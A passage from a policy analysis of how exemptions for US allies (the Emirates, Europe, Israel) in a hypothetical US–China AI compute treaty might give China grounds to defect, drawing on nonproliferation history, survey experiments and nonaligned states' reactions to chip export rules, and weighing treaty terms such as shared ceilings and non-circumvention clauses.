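Scholars discussed the 2015 article in Maddux's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017). Julia Macdonald thought the article had not overturned the view that Washington was "less tough" on valuable allies. Hal Brands quoted Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, on Pakistan's programme: "we will now set that aside for the time being." Washington had cut off aid to Pakistan over that programme in 1979. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Washington needed Pakistan, so it restored the aid.

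Miller's *Stopping the Bomb*, which includes detailed studies of France, Taiwan, Pakistan and Iran, argues that American policy moved fairly quickly from tolerating allied weapons to opposing new ones everywhere. In an H-Diplo/ISSF discussion, the historian Jayita Sarkar asked why Chinese and Indian tests had alarmed American officials about further proliferation in a way that British, French and Israeli weapons never did. Sarkar suggested that a division between rich and poor countries might be part of the answer.

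Governments may punish violations unevenly for reasons other than favouritism. Kaplow (2015) argues that they look at which other nonproliferation agreements a violator has joined. A state with a good record appears more likely to respond to pressure, so governments may treat its violation differently from an identical one by a state with a poor record. Kaplow tests this with data on membership of treaties and organisations.

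These studies measure what Washington did, and most examine a few important cases in depth. They can show that Washington treated Pakistan better in 1981 than in 1979, but not that other states broke rules as a result. That would require evidence about how those states made their decisions.

### Whether the nuclear powers' behaviour affects other states

Under Article VI of the NPT, the nuclear powers promised to negotiate toward disarmament, but many other members think the nuclear powers have not tried very hard. In *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, Knopf (2012) asks whether this makes those members less cooperative. Knopf examines how the nuclear powers' conduct might affect other states through security, bargaining, norms, domestic politics and psychology, and weighs the arguments on each side. Knopf concludes that a visible commitment to disarmament would tend to increase support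 for nonproliferation.

Knopf's summary for policymakers, the Belfer Center's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, calls perceived unfairness the strongest reason to expect a link between disarmament and nonproliferation. People who feel cheated may refuse to cooperate even when cooperation would benefit them. Governments that resent the nuclear powers' failure to disarm might therefore refuse to help enforce the NPT, even though they don't want more states to have nuclear weapons. Knopf expects the effect of disarmament to be modest and thinks it could even be the opposite, because American disarmament could worry allies that rely on American protection. The study carefully compares arguments but includes no statistical test, so it can't show how large the effect is or how often it occurs.

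Kroenig (2016), in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, found no statistical relationship between the size of the American arsenal from 1945 to 2011 and whether other states explored, sought or acquired nuclear weapons, gave others sensitive nuclear help, or supported nonproliferation in the Security Council. The arsenal shrank from about 31,000 warheads in 1967 to about 5,000 in 2011, so there was plenty of variation to study.

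But the size of an arsenal is a poor measure of unfairness. Knopf notes that states without nuclear weapons focus less on the number of warheads than on policies suggesting that the nuclear powers mean to keep them indefinitely. Even with 5,000 warheads, the United States was still allowed weapons that other NPT members had promised to go without. Since that inequality never changed after the treaty took effect, a study of arsenal size cannot estimate its effect. Neither study covers favours to partners, which are closer to an allied exemption.

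Sceptics also point to Barack Obama's first term, when Washington put new emphasis on disarmament. New Paradigms Forum's *The Incoherence of "Disarmament versus Nonproliferation"* argues that this emphasis improved the atmosphere at NPT meetings without changing what other governments did. At a summit in Tehran, the Non-Aligned Movement even endorsed Iran's interpretation of the treaty unanimously.

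### When the accused government answers with a charge of hypocrisy

Survey experiments come closer to the dispute an AI exemption might cause. In 2021 researchers presented 2,452 American adults with two invented events set in 2027. In one, a foreign government mistreated refugees, and in the other it secretly financed a candidate in a French election. In both, the United States criticised the government and promised to punish it. The researchers varied whether the government was Russia's, Turkey's or Germany's, and whether it refused to comment, denied the charge or accused the United States of having done wrong too. In the last case, respondents read that independent fact-checkers had confirmed the accusation.

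The table gives the changes in percentage points, compared with the refusal to comment.

| American conduct mentioned in the reply | Approval of the American response | Support for sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Similar and recent | −18 | −10 |
| Similar but decades old | −13 | −9 |
| Unrelated (torture of terrorism suspects) | −7 | No clear change |

The charge worked about as well from Russia as from Germany. It worked mainly because it made respondents doubt that Washington sincerely cared about the issue. In a second experiment with 3,200 people, the charge remained effective whether American officials dismissed it, justified their conduct, or admitted fault and promised reform.

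If Washington accused China of a forbidden training run in Hangzhou, and China replied that an American-operated campus in Abu Dhabi had done the same, China's example would be both similar and recent. Even people who distrust China might be persuaded if they could check the facts. But the respondents in the experiments were Americans judging their own government, so the results show how a charge of hypocrisy weakens support inside the accusing country, not how officials in Brasília or Jakarta would respond. The experiments also measured opinion after the misconduct had happened, so they can't show whether having an excuse ready makes a government more likely to misbehave.

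*Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States* (Chaudoin and Lim, 2025) reports an October 2024 survey of 6,742 people in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey, all countries outside the main blocs. Everyone read that Russia had invaded Ukraine in 2022. Some also read that the United States had accused Russian leaders of war crimes, and others read that the International Criminal Court had done so.

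Overall, the American accusation made people slightly less likely to believe that Russian leaders were guilty and less willing to support sanctions, and it lowered their trust in the United States. The court's accusation had little overall effect, but it did significantly better than the American one. People in all four countries trusted the court more, by 18 points out of 100 in Turkey and 5 in India.

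Nobody in this experiment mentioned American hypocrisy, so it measures the accuser's credibility but not why people distrusted Washington. The effects on belief were also small, about four points even in the group where the American accusation backfired most clearly. Still, the results suggest that a joint inspectorate would be a better accuser than the White House. China would have a credibility problem too. Chaudoin and Lim cite earlier research in which positive Chinese messages persuaded Indians but Chinese attacks on the United States backfired. They also cite a survey in the United States, Germany and Turkey in which respondents wanted milder punishment for their own country's allies, so people who resent a double standard may well apply one themselves.

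Governments can resent double standards and still support common rules. The Munich Security Conference's *Standard Deviation* (2024) reports that in 2024 the foreign minister of Mauritius explained that his country had supported UN resolutions on Ukraine's territorial integrity, even though "no one cares" about its own claim to the Chagos Archipelago. He wanted the rule to apply to Mauritius as well. The report also finds that other governments make the same charge of hypocrisy to play down their own violations. The wording of the charge is therefore a poor guide to whether a government wants common rules or is excusing its own conduct.

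### How unfairness can matter without being the main motive

Unfairness can help domestic opponents of restraint. Iranian lawmakers who had long disliked the NPT gained a much better argument when a state outside the treaty bombed inspected sites. The treaty's 1995 extension likewise strengthened the case of Indians who supported nuclear testing. Both groups already wanted fewer limits, and fear of sanctions or attack could outweigh their arguments for years. An AI exemption might similarly help Chinese officials or companies that already opposed limits. A leader who wanted to keep the agreement would then have to explain why Chinese laboratories should sit idle while OpenAI trained models in Abu Dhabi.

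Unfairness can also lower support for sanctions, as the American survey found. The diplomatic record is weaker evidence for this. In June 2010 Brazil and Turkey voted against new Security Council sanctions on Iran, but they had just negotiated a nuclear fuel deal with Tehran that the sanctions' supporters disregarded, which is enough to explain their votes. The resolution still passed, by twelve votes to two with one abstention. Most governments that shared Iran's grievance did not protect it. Unfairness would have more effect where enforcement needed everyone's consent, or where sanctions worked only if countries such as India and Indonesia also applied them.

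The evidence best supports the claim that unfairness makes stricter rules harder to agree on. Egypt and Brazil kept their existing commitments but refused the Additional Protocol, one of the new demands that Knopf expected resentful states to resist. Their refusals may also reflect a dislike of inspectors, but both governments have for years publicly linked them to unequal treatment. Refusal is attractive because it breaks no promise and gives other governments little to punish.

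The nuclear regime could survive weak inspections in a few countries because its basic rule, that members may not build a bomb, did not need frequent changes. A FLOP limit would have to be lowered repeatedly as methods improved. If developers became able to build a dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, negotiators would need to lower the limit to a tenth as well. China could then make the agreement obsolete without defecting, by observing the original limit and citing an exemption in Abu Dhabi as its reason for rejecting a lower one.

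### The case for security and domestic politics

The strongest argument against the view that double standards caused noncompliance is that states with the same grievance acted very differently. Egypt and Iran had the same complaint about Israel, as did India and Brazil about the NPT. Security threats, sanctions and changes of government explain the differences in their behaviour without reference to unfairness. Kroenig argues that once researchers account for security, economics and politics, American nuclear policy adds little to the explanation.

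The overall record supports this view. Experts in the 1960s expected 20 to 25 nuclear-armed states, but Scheinman (2021) notes that the number was the same as thirty years earlier, since South Africa had given up its weapons and North Korea had acquired some. According to Scheinman, the likely reasons include widespread support for the rules, cooperation among major powers and American security guarantees. The treaty was openly unequal, but it held together because most members were safer with it than without it. American chip policy lacks the domestic consensus that, according to Bell et al. (2023), made American nonproliferation promises credible for decades.

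New Lines Magazine's *The Global South's Views on Ukraine Are More Complex* similarly argues that governments' interests explain their refusal to sanction Russia better than indignation at Western hypocrisy does. Some of these governments had themselves benefited from Western double standards, and many are too repressive to care about principle.

This reply is convincing about motives, but most NPT members' compliance may hide some of the effect of unfairness. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, finds that since the late 1970s the threat of American sanctions has deterred states from starting nuclear programmes, although sanctions have not stopped programmes already under way. The states with the most to lose from sanctions never started programmes, and some of them, possibly including Egypt, may have resented the NPT enough to break it if the penalty had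 been small.

China is much less dependent on the United States than Egypt or Brazil, so their restraint is a poor guide to what China would do with a similar grievance. India's complaint about Pakistan is a closer comparison for an exemption in Abu Dhabi. India feared the weapons Pakistan could build with Chinese help and American indulgence, much as China would fear the models American companies could train on the exempt chips. The exemption would then be both unfair and dangerous to China, and China could truthfully cite either as its reason.

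## How nonaligned states would judge an exemption

China could truthfully call an exempt campus in Abu Dhabi unfair or dangerous, but whether either charge helped China would depend largely on how nonaligned governments responded. China can veto Security Council sanctions, so individual states would have to impose any penalties for defecting. Malaysia could keep hosting data centres that Chinese companies rent, or close them to Chinese customers. Singapore could check chip shipments more or less carefully. Brazil and Indonesia could side with China at the United Nations, oppose it, or abstain.

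These choices affect D, the value of China's position if the agreement collapsed. In the earlier example, which uses invented numbers, the full 5-gigawatt campus made staying worth 50 to China and leaving worth 60. If trade penalties from most of the world reduced the value of leaving by 15, to 45, China would stay. If most nonaligned governments refused to join in and the penalties reduced it by only 5, to 55, China would again have a reason to leave. The reactions of countries such as Indonesia and Brazil could therefore determine whether China stays, even if the campus doesn't change.

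### Several audiences

The governments that might judge an exemption want different things from it. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia would themselves receive the exemption, and both belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, which dates from the Cold War and has about 120 member states. The Emirates also belong to BRICS, a group of large developing economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India and China.

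India is also in BRICS, but in February 2026 it joined Pax Silica, the American-led framework that Beijing criticises as an exclusive bloc. India won an exemption from nuclear trade rules in 2008, so it would probably rather get one from AI limits too than see exemptions banned.

Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil have a more immediate grievance, because most of their companies have needed American licences for advanced chips since November 2026. Thailand has been an American treaty ally since 1954, so it is not strictly nonaligned, but it still gets worse terms than the Emirates, where G42 can buy the same chips without a licence.

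Most other states have almost no advanced compute. Researchers at Oxford counted only 32 countries with specialised AI data centres in 2025. A training threshold would bar the others from something they can't do anyway, so they would care more about who will sell them AI services and at what price.

### Reactions to the American chip rules

The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put most nonaligned states in its middle tier. India, the Gulf states and Malaysia each worked mainly to improve their own terms. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, visited Washington in February 2025, and the joint statement promised a plan for building American AI infrastructure in India. The Gulf states negotiated their own purchases. In July 2025, shortly after reports that Washington might restrict chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand, Malaysia began to require permits for re-exporting American AI chips.

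Reactions to the November 2026 rule were similar. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong of Singapore responded within a day. *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports his position that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but can help American officials carry out checks there. Singapore had helped with such checks in June 2025 at Megaspeed, a data centre company that Washington has since blacklisted on suspicion of diverting chips to China.

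Wong also played down the damage. Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's chip revenue on paper, but users in the country had only about 1 percent of the chips, and he wanted to protect that share. But he publicly called American claims that Singapore had excess capacity "misguided and wrong", according to a headline in The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

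The cooperation earned Singapore some credit. On 1 December Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, said Washington wanted Singapore "to shape the standard for trusted AI data centres", according to AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026). If a later agreement exempted "trusted" sites, Singapore might rather help write the definition than campaign against it.

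Malaysia has more to lose because it has attracted nearly $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that, two days after Washington announced the rule, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani told operators to comply with it. Johari, who was in Shenzhen that day, also asked Washington to clarify how the rule treats data centres that serve third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026).

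His ministry then found the rule hard to enforce. On 1 December Johari told parliament that officials lacked complete records of who was importing Nvidia's chips and had asked Washington for a list, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Malaysia has 117 approved data centre projects to monitor. Sanctions after a Chinese defection would be hard to enforce for the same reason, even in countries willing to apply them.

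Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told the same parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but would not agree to shut out investors from China or anywhere else. He was much clearer about this refusal than about the conditions. According to The Straits Times, he said that chips American companies make in Malaysia could go only to the United States, but the November rule deals with advanced chips going into Malaysia. He may have been describing a separate negotiation.

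That refusal has an obvious commercial basis. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) puts the China-linked share of Southeast Asia's data centre capacity at between 32 and 63 percent. The range is too wide to be very useful, but even a third would make strict sanctions on Chinese customers expensive for the region.

Indonesia took the most conciliatory tone. In July a deputy minister had described the country as "nowhere" in the AI supply chain, and *Indonesia 'nowhere' in global AI supply chain, deputy minister says* (Juwita, 2026) reports an official complaint that other countries were turning technology chokepoints into weapons. After the rule appeared, the communications minister, Meutya Hafid, said that "Indonesia prioritizes dialogue" and told data centre operators to find out who their customers were and what those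 customers were computing. She also planned to ask American officials how complying companies could keep their access, according to *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (Antara News, 2026).

Thai officials expected the rule to do little harm. The central bank noted that it was not a ban, according to Reuters' *Thai central bank sees limited impact from US AI chip curbs* (2026). The Board of Investment was reassured that Thailand's main digital investors are American, according to Bangkokbiznews' *‘BOI’ มั่นใจสหรัฐคุมส่งออกชิปไม่กระทบไทย ชี้อนุมัติโครงการคุณภาพ* (2026). But the exemption for American-headquartered firms may be a problem for Thai companies. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) points out that it could give those firms an advantage over other operators in Thailand. An AI agreement that exempted American-run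 sites abroad could cause resentment in the host country for the same reason.

Brazil has the worst relations with Washington of the five. Its government began by assessing the rule's impact, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). Queiroz (2026) explains in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* that the rule could affect private data centres and a supercomputer that the federal government wants to buy. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticizes Washington for never explaining why it listed Brazil, and suggests that a project at the port of Pecém, where TikTok is the planned customer, may be the reason.

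For Brazil, the chip rule is part of a larger quarrel with the United States. Galão (2026), in *Governo Trump restringe venda de chips e ataca agronegócio do Brasil*, reports that Donald Trump had also demanded that the Philippines stop buying Brazilian food. Brazil has taken the United States to the World Trade Organization over tariffs, not chips. A Brazilian government already in this quarrel might well welcome Chinese criticism of an American exemption, whatever its terms.

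These polite replies are weak evidence that the five governments consider the rule fair. All five want licences, and Washington has said it may punish countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or new licence rules, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). In late November Nvidia reportedly stopped sending servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, which gave their ministers another reason to be careful. In these reports, none of the five compared its treatment with that of the Emirates. If an agreement bound everyone, they could cite a common rule and might speak more freely.

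### What they ask for at BRICS, the United Nations and New Delhi

Governments speak more openly in group statements because no single government attracts Washington's attention. In July 2025, BRICS leaders meeting in Rio de Janeiro issued a separate statement on AI that called for rules made through the United Nations, respect for each country's digital sovereignty, and access to the technology for developing countries. The United Arab Emirates, the country most likely to benefit from an exemption, endorsed the statement as a BRICS member, and other members would quote it to oppose the exemption.

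At the United Nations, most governments have avoided choosing between American and Chinese proposals. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on trustworthy AI and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop it, both by consensus. More than 120 states sponsored the first and more than 140 the second. The UN has 193 members, so at least 67 must have sponsored both.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is due to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. The vote shows that many states will oppose Washington on AI when they risk little by doing so. It is poor evidence that they would support a Chinese breach, because they were voting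 for a UN body that Washington happened to reject. The dialogue would be an awkward place to settle a dispute over an exemption, because its mandate excludes military matters and China's complaint would partly concern military advantage.

The same month, India hosted an AI summit in New Delhi that focused on spreading the technology's benefits. The United States and China both endorsed the final declaration, which included a voluntary charter on widening access to AI. The American delegate, Michael Kratsios, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." If Washington later agreed on global limits with Beijing alone, many attendees would remember that remark.

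In all of these settings, developing countries mainly asked for more AI. An agreement would instead limit training, and many governments might see that limit as a way to stop them from catching up. They could then object less to the Emirates having an exemption than to being unable to get one themselves.

### Gulf, European and Israeli exemptions

Nobody has asked these governments how they would react to an exemption, so the readings below are inferences from their interests and past positions.

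| Government | Gulf exemption | European exemption | Israeli exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer states with little compute | Development, if they get access | A privilege of the rich | Favouritism |
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Favouritism toward a competitor | A privilege, but a familiar one | Favouritism, and an insult over Gaza |
| Brazil | Favouritism | A standard it could try to meet | Favouritism |
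| India | A precedent to claim | A precedent to claim | A precedent to claim quietly |
| The Emirates and Saudi Arabia | Deserved | A reason to ask for the same | Best left undiscussed |

A *Gulf exemption* would divide nonaligned states the most. The Emirates can present themselves as a developing country that has escaped dependence on oil. To support that case, they announced a $1 billion programme of AI projects for Africa in November 2025. G42 also hopes to export AI services. An East African health ministry that could use a model running in Abu Dhabi might see this as the first exemption to benefit it.

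Malaysia would see the Emirates as a competitor, because investors who could train larger models in Abu Dhabi than in Johor, where many of Malaysia's data centres are, would have a good reason to move. Even a poor state might change its mind about the exemption if OpenAI used most of the chips and African customers received a small remainder, since the development argument would then seem to promote an American company. The Emirates could make a much better case by publishing how much of the campus they reserved for poorer countries.

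A *European exemption* would probably cause less anger than its size suggests. Five gigafactories would hold about 1.25 million H100-equivalents, roughly thirty times as many as Nvidia's planned site in Israel. But European buyers would run them for European purposes, and Washington would not obviously be rewarding a client state. The European Union could also say that it had earned looser limits by regulating its companies under its AI law. Brazil or India could try to meet such a condition. Governments in Africa and Asia would still notice that Europe was again favoured by an unequal treaty, as it is under the NPT, where two European states keep nuclear weapons and several others host American ones.

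An *Israeli exemption* would involve the fewest chips and offend the most governments. In June 2025 the General Assembly demanded a ceasefire in Gaza by 149 votes to 12. Brazil has joined South Africa's genocide case against Israel at the International Court of Justice, and Indonesia and Malaysia have long refused diplomatic relations with Israel. Critics of Israel also object to its military use of computing. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after reports that the unit stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on the company's servers. Few of these governments would be persuaded by an assurance that exempt chips in Israel were for civilian research.

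After the wars with Iran, nonaligned states would find it hard not to compare an AI exemption with the treatment of nuclear weapons. Israel has nuclear weapons, is outside the NPT, and has twice attacked Iran, which is a member. An AI exemption would give Israel privileged treatment under a second set of rules. BRICS leaders condemned the 2025 strikes on Iran but did not name Israel or the United States, and India and the United Arab Emirates both accepted the wording.

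However, neither India nor the United Arab Emirates would be likely to lead a campaign. India abstained in the June 2025 vote on Gaza and buys Israeli weapons. The Emirates have had diplomatic relations with Israel since 2020 and came under Iranian attack in 2026.

China would face an awkward choice between basing its complaint on Israel's exemption and basing it on the UAE's. More governments would be receptive to a complaint about Israel, but many of them would think the site at Mevo Carmel too small to justify ending the agreement. It would have about 40,000 H100-equivalents, enough for around five runs of 10^26 FLOP a year, against about thirty for the first phase in Abu Dhabi. The same governments might accept a Chinese withdrawal over the full Abu Dhabi campus as proportionate, but fewer would be receptive to that complaint because more of them would have friendly relations or business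 with the UAE.

### Whether resentment of Washington would help Beijing

A government such as Indonesia could, without contradicting itself, condemn an exemption for the Emirates, ask for one of its own, and still oppose a forbidden training run in Hangzhou. Similarly, some members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group disliked India's exemption in 2008 but let it pass, and few of them accepted China's later defence of its reactor sales to Pakistan.

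Indonesia's reaction to a Chinese training run above the limit would depend on whether its officials accepted the premise of the agreement, that such training could endanger everyone. If they did, they would have to oppose a run in Hangzhou, but they would have the same reason to oppose one in Abu Dhabi. An American exemption would then strengthen China's complaint without excusing a Chinese breach. If they thought the danger was exaggerated, neither run would worry them much, and they would see the dispute as two rich competitors fighting over market share. They would have no strong reason to defend China, but little reason to punish it.

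If China defected, it may need only to give nonaligned states a respectable reason to stay neutral, even if they rejected its argument about fairness. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, 141 states voted in the General Assembly to deplore the invasion. Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand were among them, but of these five only Singapore then imposed its own sanctions. These governments could likewise condemn a Chinese defection and keep trading with China. An allied exemption would make that easier to explain at home, since a minister could say that both sides had broken the spirit of the agreement.

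Nonaligned states' judgment would also depend on how China responded. Most governments would see shutting out American inspectors as a matter between the two powers. A matching exemption might even earn China goodwill if it put the extra chips in Indonesia or Brazil. A secret training run would be much harder to defend, because China would have exposed everyone to the risk without telling them. Withdrawal with proper notice would fall somewhere in between, and it would give governments that host Chinese data centres time to decide what to do about them.

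Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand have cooperated with Washington partly because they wanted Nvidia's chips. If China could supply enough good chips, loans and engineers to replace what Washington might withhold, these governments could more easily sympathize with Beijing. At present, a state that openly sided with Beijing would risk its supply of American chips for a principle it might not hold very strongly.

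### A council of two

Nonaligned governments might also disagree that the exemption was the main injustice. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let them join, but they would sit on the Executive Council only if the United States and China admitted them. India, which has wanted a permanent seat on the Security Council for decades, would see an extra allowance for Abu Dhabi as a minor favour compared with China's own position.

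The arrangement would also affect ordinary research. Suppose Brazil joined and its government bought a supercomputer with 1,000 H100-equivalents. At the speeds assumed earlier, the machine would reach 10^22 FLOP in about seven hours. A university would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors for any longer training run. Brazil already resents needing Washington's permission to buy chips, and it would then also need Beijing's permission each time it wanted to use them for a full day's training.

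If China accused the United States of favouring Abu Dhabi, Brazilian diplomats could agree but also question China's veto over São Paulo. China could respond by proposing Council seats for Brazil, India and Indonesia, which would probably gain it more goodwill than criticising double standards again. But the Council acts by consensus, so each new member could block China as well as the United States. China has not yet indicated whether it would accept that.

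## Treaty terms that would weaken China's case

Council seats for Brazil or India would change who votes on a dispute, but the campus in Abu Dhabi would still be exempt. Negotiators could instead use the treaty itself to settle how partners' compute is treated, before anyone has a finished campus to defend. Six kinds of terms could help, though none would remove all three grounds for defection. Some would weaken China's strategic reason to defect but give it a clearer legal right to do so if Washington cheats.

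### Counting partner compute against an American ceiling

A treaty could cap the total compute available to the United States and count some chips abroad toward the cap, much as American submarines based in Scotland counted toward American limits. The best test is probably who uses the chips. A chip would count as American, wherever it is, if an American company owns, operates or rents it. OpenAI's share of Stargate UAE would count, but chips that an Emirati hospital used for its own models would not.

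A simpler version puts all of a partner's chips under a shared ceiling. Suppose each bloc may have 20 million H100-equivalents. The American bloc starts at its limit, including five European gigafactories and the first phase of Stargate UAE. The Gulf partner then expands. The figures are illustrative.

| | At signing | Gulf site at 1 GW | Gulf site at 5 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18.5 | 17.5 | 12.75 |
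| Europe | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Gulf partner | 0.25 | 1.25 | 6 |
| Bloc total | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Switched off in the United States | 0 | 1 | 5.75 |

When the Gulf site reached 1 gigawatt, American companies would have to switch off a million H100-equivalents at home. They would choose their oldest chips. A million H100s would have cost about $31 billion at 2025 prices, but the loss would be smaller because they use more electricity than newer chips for the same work. At 5 gigawatts, the United States would have to give up almost a third of its domestic compute. Washington would probably stop the expansion well before then, as China would want.

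This weakens China's strategic reason to leave more than any other remedy, because the Gulf chips replace American chips instead of adding to them. It also gives China a legal right it might otherwise lack, because the United States would be in breach if the bloc reached 21 million, even if Abu Dhabi had caused the excess.

China would still worry about chips that American companies had switched off, because the companies could restart them within hours if the agreement collapsed. SALT II, the 1979 treaty on American and Soviet strategic weapons, dealt with a similar problem by requiring each side to dismantle or destroy weapons above its limit. An AI treaty could require companies to move surplus chips into sealed storage, which would take longer to reverse.

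The ceiling might bind only one bloc. If China and its partners had 7.5 million H100-equivalents, a Chinese-run site in Pakistan could add a million without China having to switch anything off. American critics would call this a licence to catch up, and Chinese critics would answer that export controls stopped China from using its allowance. Verification could not settle this disagreement. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* describes it as a basic problem for Plan A, because terms that let China catch up would be hard for Washington to accept, while terms that preserved the American lead would look like containment to Beijing.

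Partners may also refuse to have their chips counted in the American total. The European Union is very unlikely to let Washington decide how many chips a German laboratory could run, and Britain and France refused similar treatment for their missiles. But leaving Europe out of the American total would let the United States add 1.25 million H100-equivalents at home while Europe expanded without a limit. A separate European ceiling would be fairer. The Emirates might be easier to persuade because they depend on American chips and operators, but they would have to ask Washington for room in the American total whenever they wanted to expand.

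Counting by use would avoid some of this resentment, but companies could evade it more easily. G42 could train a model under its own name and then license it to an American company. The treaty would also have to count training that a foreign company did for an American one, and inspectors would have to examine contracts as well as chips.

### Equal allowances for each side's partners

Negotiators could let each power choose partner sites that may hold, say, 500,000 H100-equivalents beyond its own ceiling. The United States might use its allowance in Abu Dhabi and China in Pakistan. The treaty would then grant China, up to a limit, the matching exemption it might otherwise take without American consent.

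The remedy mainly weakens China's public excuse for defecting. Chinese diplomats would struggle to allege a double standard while Chinese engineers were building a site under the same clause. The remedy does less to weaken the strategic reason for defecting if China can't get enough chips to fill its allowance, so Beijing would probably ask for guaranteed sales as well. Washington would then have to choose between supplying chips to a rival's partner and offering an allowance that China couldn't fill.

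Equal allowances would also put a large amount of compute at a second site. A site with 500,000 H100-equivalents could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about six days. If the agreement exists because such a run might endanger everyone, a second exempt site adds to the danger, even if it is fair to China. The allowance should therefore cover only the number of chips, and the training threshold should still apply at both sites. Hospitals and businesses could then use the extra capacity, but training runs above the threshold would still be illegal.

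Some countries would be hard to assign to either side. Malaysia hosts both American and Chinese companies, and India would object to being anyone's partner. Others could side with whichever power offered them more. Friedman expects Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and other host or supplier states to bargain over exemptions, security guarantees and shares of the industry. If an allowance belonged to the two powers, every host government would have a reason to seek competing offers from them.

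### A non-circumvention clause and the dispute over SALT II

A non-circumvention clause would bar the United States from doing through another country, such as the United Arab Emirates, what it had promised not to do at home. Article XII of the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1979) commits each side not to circumvent the treaty "through any other state or states" or by other means, but it does not define circumvention.

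The vagueness was part of a compromise. A November 1975 draft, held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, has separate articles on non-circumvention and non-transfer. The Soviet Union wanted explicit language to stop the United States from giving cruise missile technology to its European allies. In 1978, Soviet negotiators tentatively accepted instead a general promise not to circumvent the treaty. Both governments could then claim that the clause supported them.

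According to the Heritage Foundation's *European Reactions to SALT II* (1979), Washington insisted that it could still transfer cruise missile technology, while the Soviets reportedly held that transferring either the missiles or just the technology would circumvent the treaty. Defence Secretary Harold Brown had already told NATO ministers in December 1977 that the United States had made no commitment to withhold the technology.

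European governments were also worried about a temporary protocol to SALT II, which barred both powers from deploying land- or sea-based cruise missiles with ranges above 600 kilometres. Vance (1978) reported in *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State* that the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had reaffirmed that these limits would end with the protocol. The Europeans still feared that Moscow would demand an extension as a condition of the next treaty, and would use Article XII to block transfers in the meantime.

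The dispute never had to be settled, because SALT II never entered into force. In 1980 Britain agreed to buy the Trident C-4, a missile named in the treaty. Had the treaty been binding, Moscow could have called the sale circumvention, and Washington could have defended it as normal cooperation with an ally. Such questions would have gone to a joint commission with no neutral member to break a tie.

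START I, the 1991 treaty that cut the American and Soviet arsenals, dealt with Britain more openly. According to an analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists, both sides acknowledged that American cooperation with Britain was the only existing arrangement under which either of them transferred strategic weapons to another state. The United States had to notify Moscow of those transfers. The treaty didn't end the cooperation, but Moscow knew about the exception when it accepted the treaty.

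An AI treaty could combine the two approaches by forbidding a member to provide chips, remote access, money, staff or model weights for a training run abroad that the member could not allow at home. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who has them can run it. The treaty could also list existing exceptions by site and chip count. If OpenAI carried out a forbidden run in Abu Dhabi, the United States would be in breach even if the United Arab Emirates had never joined.

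A clause against circumvention would give China a legal basis for objecting to compute that the treaty doesn't count, so it would weaken China's case only if Washington obeyed it. But a precise list of what the clause prohibits would also limit what China could call a violation, and other governments, such as Brazil's, could check an accusation against the text. A vague clause like Article XII would let China call every new chip shipment circumvention.

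The clause would limit Washington's freedom to help its partners, who would lose services they may have planned around. Beijing would have to accept the same rule for Chinese companies in Pakistan or Malaysia. The clause would probably fail first over ordinary business, such as an American engineer taking a job at G42 and bringing useful knowledge. Negotiators could exempt individual job changes, but companies would then have a reason to move whole teams.

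### Criteria that any state could meet

A treaty could exempt sites that meet set conditions instead of exempting named countries. The certification in Belfield's proposed chip agreement offers a model, since it would be open to any state. The conditions might include a fixed chip count, permanent inspection, a public list of large customers and a share of computing time for poorer countries.

Letting all countries apply for exemptions on the same terms would do most to weaken China's *accepted justification*. Indonesia and Malaysia could apply on the same terms as the Emirates, and India would not need to negotiate a special favour. The current American arrangement for G42 does nearly the opposite, because it names its beneficiaries. CSET also recommends a principled framework in place of separate Gulf deals, although its aim is to make American AI exports more competitive.

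Published exemption criteria could worsen China's strategic position. If 20 states qualified and each received 100,000 H100-equivalents, the exempt total would be 2 million, eight times the first phase in Abu Dhabi. The treaty would need an overall limit and a way to divide it. Auctioning shares would favour the Gulf, while allocating them by population would favour India and China's poorer partners.

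The United States would lose a reward it can now give to friends, and Abu Dhabi would lose some of its advantage over Johor. Israel might have to admit foreign inspectors to sensitive sites, which it has long resisted, or give up the exemption. China would lose a good complaint and might see American companies win most of the contracts in newly eligible countries.

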